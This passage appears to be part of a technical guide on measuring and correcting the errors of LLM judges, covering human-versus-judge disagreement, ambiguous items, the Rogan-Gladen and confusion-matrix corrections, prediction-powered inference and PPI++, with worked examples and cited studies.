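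The two procedures covered different questions, 22 in the first and 14 in the second, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o's labels may also have helped the assessors notice support they would have overlooked. To investigate the disagreements, Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 disputed pairs from scratch. Where the original assessors had also worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the disputed pairs and with the assessor on 31%. Some assessors had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others seemed to rely on what they already knew about the subject.

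If we take this person's label as the standard for disputed pairs and accept every label on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, GPT-4o was right about 78% of the time and the assessors about 70%. These are rough estimates, because only one person settled the disputes and nobody checked the agreed labels. They still suggest that the original 56% understates GPT-4o's accuracy.

The 72.1% figure is no better a measure of accuracy, because the assessors' labels were no longer independent of the judge's. Editing may produce better labels for other uses, but a developer who wants to test the judge should have annotators label at least the test sample without seeing the judge's output. Someone who didn't label the sample can then review the disagreements without knowing which label came from the judge.

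### Judges differ most on ambiguous items

Ambiguous items have a small effect on overall accuracy but can account for most of a judge's mistakes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 60 judges, made by combining ten recent models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges decided whether 600 answers to very difficult exam questions matched the reference answers, and their average accuracy was 96.5%.

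All 60 judges gave the same verdict on 429 of the answers, and at least 90% of them agreed on another 124. Agreement was lower on the remaining 47, which the researchers called ambiguous and settled by hand. The judges' average accuracy on these was 64.4%. These 47 were 8% of the answers, but the judges made 1,004 of their 1,267 errors on them.

The overall figure is probably somewhat too high, because the judges were measured partly against their own verdicts. When at least 90% of them agreed, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct, so a mistake that all 60 judges made could never count against them. If the unanimous verdict was wrong on 5% of those 429 answers, average accuracy would be about 93%. The judges had reference answers to compare with, which makes unanimous mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

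The judges' accuracy also differed much more on the ambiguous answers than on the others. Overall, gpt-oss 120b was 97.9% accurate and Gemini 3.7 Flash 94.1%, but on the ambiguous answers they were 81.4% and 33.7% accurate. Nearly all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were lenient. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may have favoured the answers because a related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had written all of them.

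Removing contested items from a test can hide differences between judges that a developer needs to see. Without the 47 ambiguous answers, gpt-oss 120b would be 99.4% accurate and Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2%, so the choice between them would seem not to matter. It is better to keep these items, have several people label them, and report the judge's results on them separately.

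## Can a judge's error counts be corrected?

Developers often use a judge to estimate how common each kind of error is, and the judge's mistakes bias those estimates. In the running example, people labelled 4% of the units as incorrect, but Judge A labelled 2.5% as incorrect and Judge B labelled 6.1%.

| Label | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 10.0% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Irrelevant | 6.0% | 4.7% | 6.5% |
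| Incorrect | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| All errors | 20.0% | 12.6% | 23.2% |

Judge B's figure for missing content is close to the human one only because the 52 units it wrongly labels missing nearly offset the 46 missing units it labels as something else. In another batch, these errors might not cancel out. A developer who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can use those rates to correct its counts and recover the true shares.

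### The correction with two labels

Suppose we only want to know what share x of the units is faulty, so any error label counts as a flag. The argument for balanced accuracy already used the relation between x and the share that the judge flags:

share flagged = recall × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

Solving for x gives

x = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For Judge A this is (0.126 − 0.04) / (0.47 − 0.04) = 0.20, and for Judge B it is (0.232 − 0.12) / (0.68 − 0.12) = 0.20. Both match the human figure exactly, but only because we measured the judges' error rates on the same 1,000 units. The formula is useful for new units that nobody has labelled. If Judge A flags 16.9% of a new batch, we estimate that 30% of the batch is faulty.

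In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is using an imperfect screening test. It is also called "adjusted count", the name used in *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers, which GPT-5.4 had labelled as similar or not similar. On 164 calibration pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87%) and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar (3.2%). Because that false-alarm rate comes from only 94 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If few of the 65,704 pairs are truly similar, the corrected result depends heavily on where in that range the rate falls.

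The correction fails when a judge flags nothing. In the batch of ordering conversations where reviewers found 23 defects and the automatic check found none, recall and the false-alarm rate were both zero, so the formula gives 0/0. *Catching One in Five* points out that no correction could recover the true rate from that output. A different output might have helped. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check that approved or rejected conversations didn't use these notes.

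### When the mix of errors changes

The two-label correction works when errors become more or less common, but it can fail when the mix of error types changes. Judge A's 47% recall on all errors is an average of its recall on missing (40%), irrelevant (60%) and incorrect units (45%), weighted by how common each type was in the labelled sample.

Suppose a developer improves a system's fact-checking and relevance but makes its answers much too short. In the next batch, 30% of the units are faulty, all because of missing content. Judge A flags 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.04 = 14.8% of the batch, and the correction gives (0.148 − 0.04) / 0.43 = 25%. The table shows the result for other batches in which 30% of the units are faulty.

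| Errors in the new batch | Judge A flags | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as before | 16.9% | 30.0% |
| All missing | 14.8% | 25.1% |
| All incorrect | 16.3% | 28.6% |
| All irrelevant | 20.8% | 39.1% |

Judge A treats each kind of unit exactly as it did before. The estimates are wrong only because the correction combines three kinds of error that the judge finds at different rates.

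### The correction with all four labels

The solution is to keep the labels separate. Let c, m, i and w be the true shares of correct, missing, irrelevant and incorrect units in the new batch. Each row of Judge A's confusion matrix shows how the judge divides one kind of unit among its labels. For example, it calls 2% of correct units missing, 36% of missing units missing, none of the irrelevant units missing and 5% of the incorrect units missing. We can write one equation for each label the judge uses:

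share labelled correct = 0.96c + 0.60m + 0.40i + 0.55w

share labelled missing = 0.02c + 0.36m + 0.05w

share labelled irrelevant = 0.01c + 0.02m + 0.55i + 0.10w

share labelled incorrect = 0.01c + 0.02m + 0.05i + 0.30w

In the batch where all errors are missing content, Judge A labels 85.2% of the units correct, 12.2% missing, 1.3% irrelevant and 1.3% incorrect. Solving the four equations gives c = 0.70, m = 0.30 and i = w = 0, which matches the batch's true shares. This is the same as multiplying the judge's shares by the inverse of the matrix of rates at which the judge gives each label to each true category.

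Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe this extension in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which is mainly about the two-label case. They tested it in a simulation with 1,000 papers, six grades from "strong reject" to "strong accept", and a judge that overused the middle grades. They estimated the judge's error rates from 200 labelled examples. The true number of "weak accept" papers was 250. The judge's count averaged 312 before correction and 265 after.

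The correction didn't help with every grade. For "strong accept", the judge's count was 7 too low and the corrected count was 7 too high. The corrected counts also varied more. Judging by the published standard errors, the corrected number of "weak reject" papers typically varied by about 37 from one run to the next, while the judge's own count was wrong by 22 on average. A developer with only one run would probably have done better without the correction for that grade.

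Correcting for a model's errors can change estimates from real data considerably. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to look for signs of mental ill health in 2,977 UK police incident logs. The model found at least some evidence in 29.4% of them. Adjusting for its errors lowered the estimate to 22.9%, with a 95% interval from 19.4% to 26.7%. The share labelled "uncertain" fell from 17.3% to 5.7%, but the share with strong evidence rose from 12.1%. Correcting only the total would not have shown that the two categories changed in opposite directions.

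### Rare labels and similar errors make the result unstable

The full correction magnifies small errors in the judge's measured rates, especially for rare labels. Judge A called 8 of the 800 correct units incorrect, a rate of 1%, but with a sample of this size the true rate could be about 2%. Correcting Judge A's original output with that rate would give an estimate of about 1.1% of units incorrect, instead of 4%.

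*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that false alarms matter more as a label gets rarer, because they come from the large number of units without the error. To estimate how often a rare error occurs, developers therefore need people to check many error-free units, as well as enough units with the error to measure recall. When the false-alarm rate is far below the share the judge reports, the paper favors monitoring the judge's error rates over applying the correction all the time.

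The correction is also unstable if the judge responds to two kinds of error almost identically. Suppose it accepts 60% of both missing and incorrect units. It labels 22% of missing units "missing" and 18% "incorrect", and the reverse for incorrect units. The gap between the two labels in its output is only 4% of the true gap, so a sampling error of one percentage point in the output gap changes the estimated gap by 25 points. If the judge treated the two kinds identically, the equations would have no unique solution. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) discusses a bound on the estimation error that grows as the matrix approaches this state. Merging the two labels solves the problem. This is safe here because the judge flags both kinds at the same rate, so their mix doesn't affect the total.

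Unstable equations can produce negative shares. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, avoid inverting the matrix. They calculate a confidence interval for every cell of the matrix and for every share in the classifier's output, then keep every non-negative solution consistent with those intervals. Each label's interval runs from its lowest to its highest share among these solutions. Li, Han and Ma prove that the resulting intervals are never wider than those from an earlier method that solves the equations using intervals in place of numbers.

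Li and colleagues estimate how many times more common each label is in the new data than in the old. If the labelled sample has so few units with a given label that all of that label's cells could be zero, their constraints set no upper limit on its ratio. The unlimited interval isn't much use for planning, but it correctly reflects how little information the labelled sample contains. They tested the method on text and image classifiers, not on LLM judges.

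### How precise is the corrected share?

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval for the two-label correction that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. It is based on the following approximation, where f is the share flagged among n new units, r is recall measured on m₁ faulty units, and a is the false-alarm rate measured on m₀ error-free units:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + x²r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − x)²a(1 − a)/m₀] / (r − a)²

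The method adds one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate before calculating the interval, so that a small sample can't produce a rate of exactly 0% or 100%. A judge can easily label enough new units to make the first term negligible. The other two depend on the human labels and don't shrink as the judge labels more units. The denominator is the square of Youden's J, so a judge that barely distinguishes faulty units from good ones gives very wide intervals.

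With the 200 faulty and 800 error-free units in the running example, Judge A's corrected estimate of 20% has a margin of error of about 4.1 percentage points. With the full correction, the margin is 4.4 points for the total and 3.2 points for the share of incorrect units, which is large for a share of only 4%. In the changed batch, where the true share of missing units is 30%, the margin is about 8 points because we measured the judge's behaviour on only 100 missing units.

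Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of human labels:

m₁ / m₀ ≈ (share flagged / share accepted) × √((1 − recall) / false-alarm rate)

For Judge A and 1,000 labels, the rule gives 344 faulty and 656 error-free units, which reduces the margin from 4.1 to 3.7 points. A developer would start with a small pilot sample, such as ten units of each kind, to get rough error rates. Finding 344 faulty units is difficult when only 20% of units are faulty, because people would have to label about 1,720 random units. Counting the errors among those units would give a margin of 1.9 points. The rule is more useful for someone who already has a collection of known errors.

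In simulations with 200 labelled examples, Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw scores almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy. Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes on 10% of the comparisons, the correction moved all six models' average win rates closer to those from human votes.

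But removing bias can add enough noise to make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked the six models 100 times, each time drawing a different sample of human votes for the correction.

| Judge | Share of human votes used | Correct ranking, raw scores | Correct ranking, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
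| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, so the correction helped only when there were many more human votes to estimate its error rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, takes the judge's average on the new units and adds the average difference between human and judge labels (human minus judge) in the labelled sample. People called 20% of the labelled units faulty and Judge A flagged 12.6%, so the method adds 7.4 percentage points to the share of new units that Judge A flags. It doesn't divide by J, so a weak judge doesn't widen the intervals as much.

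A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = human share in the labelled sample + λ × (share flagged in the new units − share flagged in the labelled sample)

This is ordinary prediction-powered inference when λ is 1, and the judge has no influence when λ is 0. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the variance, which is about 0.62 for Judge A if the number of new units is very large. Fiedler shows that the two-label correction follows the same formula with λ = 1/J, or 2.33 for Judge A. The methods therefore differ only in how much a change in the judge's flag rate moves the estimate.

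The table compares them for Judge A. The margins are for 1,000 labelled units and an unlimited number of new units from the same distribution. The last two columns show the estimates for two batches in which the distribution has changed.

| Method | λ | Margin, no change | 40% faulty, same mix | 30% faulty, all missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | ±2.5 points | 20.0% | 20.0% |
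| PPI++ | 0.62 | ±2.1 points | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | ±2.3 points | 28.6% | 22.2% |
| Two-label correction | 2.33 | ±4.1 points | 40.0% | 25.1% |
| Four-label correction | – | ±4.4 points | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the two-label correction in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. The proof assumes that the labelled sample and the new units come from the same distribution. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 41 to 49 human votes per pair. The 90% intervals had an average width of 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, and 0.76 to 0.96 for the two-label correction, whose intervals were too wide to be of much use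 in estimating a win rate. The human votes alone would have given a width of about 0.25, so these weak judges probably added no precision.

Lee and colleagues recommend the two-label correction when the share of errors has changed since people labelled the sample. In a simulation, they kept the true accuracy of the new data at 50% and varied the accuracy of the labelled sample from 25% to 75%. Only the two-label correction stayed unbiased. Prediction-powered inference relies on the average gap between human and judge labels staying the same, but this gap usually changes when errors become more common.

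A developer who can label a random sample from every new batch should therefore use PPI++, and one who must reuse an old sample needs one of the other corrections. The four-label version is safer if the mix of errors may have changed, as long as people have labelled enough units of each kind.

### Does the judge err in the same way on new data?

Both the two-label and four-label corrections assume that the judge assigns labels to each kind of unit at the same rates in the new data as in the labelled sample. The four-label version makes this more plausible by separating the kinds of error, but an omission may still be harder to detect in a long answer than in a short one. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating a separate confusion matrix for each group, such as long and short answers, and then combining the corrected results, though each extra matrix requires more human labels.

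The assumption is especially risky when a developer uses one set of error rates to compare two systems. In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large's J was far lower for Gemma 3 12B than for Qwen 2.5 7B, but Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Two-label correction, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
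| Two-label correction, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labelled samples | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the correction with shared rates made the error much larger. Using separate rates removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. Fiedler advises researchers to report J for every system, along with the difference in J and its confidence interval. He also advises making weaker claims when J is low or differs between systems.

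### Would human labels alone be better?

In the running example, 1,000 human labels give a margin of error of 2.5 points on their own and 4.1 points when we use them to correct Judge A. If the labelled units come from the batch of interest, the two-label correction therefore makes the estimate less precise, and it would need about 2.7 times as many labels to match the precision of the human labels alone. The correction is useful when we can reuse one labelled sample for many later batches.

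Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction would beat human labels alone, assuming an unlimited number of judged units. If the judge is equally good at recognising correct and faulty units, it must classify more than about 85% of each correctly, even in the most favourable case, where half of the units are faulty. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

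*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for eight models judging one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would have saved human labels on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and none would have on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, would have needed about 30% fewer labels than direct checking. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. These figures favour the judges because they leave out the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to measure the error rates.

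PPI++ can set λ close to zero when the judge is poor, so neither comparison applies to it. In large samples, it is never less precise than using human labels alone, although estimating λ from a small sample can add some noise.

### Correcting for errors in the human labels

All these methods estimate what people would have said about the new units, including their mistakes. Choi and colleagues extend the two-label correction to cases where the human labels are also imperfect. If people find a share s of the true errors and wrongly flag a share h of the error-free units, then

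true share = (share people flag − h) / (s − h)

Suppose the annotators in the running example find 80% of the true errors and wrongly flag 2% of the error-free units. They flagged 20% of all units, so the true share of errors is (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 23%.

The same approach can correct the judge's error rates. Judge A flagged 94 of the units that people called faulty and 32 of those they called correct. But people wrongly called some of the 94 faulty and overlooked real errors in some of the 32. Choi and colleagues' equations account for both kinds of human mistake and give Judge A a recall of 51% instead of 47%, and a false-alarm rate of 1.1% instead of 4%.

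This second step assumes that the judge and the annotators make their mistakes independently once we know whether a unit is truly faulty. In the example, the annotators overlook about 46 of 231 true errors, and the assumption implies that Judge A finds about half of those 46. But an omission that is hard for people to notice may also be hard for a judge. If Judge A misses all 46, its true recall is at most 94/231, or 41%, so the correction should have lowered the estimate of 47% instead of raising it to 51%.

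Choi and colleagues derive these formulas but don't test them, since their benchmarks have known answers. To use the formulas, a developer needs a sample with more reliable labels, for example from expert adjudication, to measure the annotators' error rates. The developer can also use that sample to test the independence assumption, by checking whether the judge misses a larger share of the errors that annotators overlooked than of those they found.
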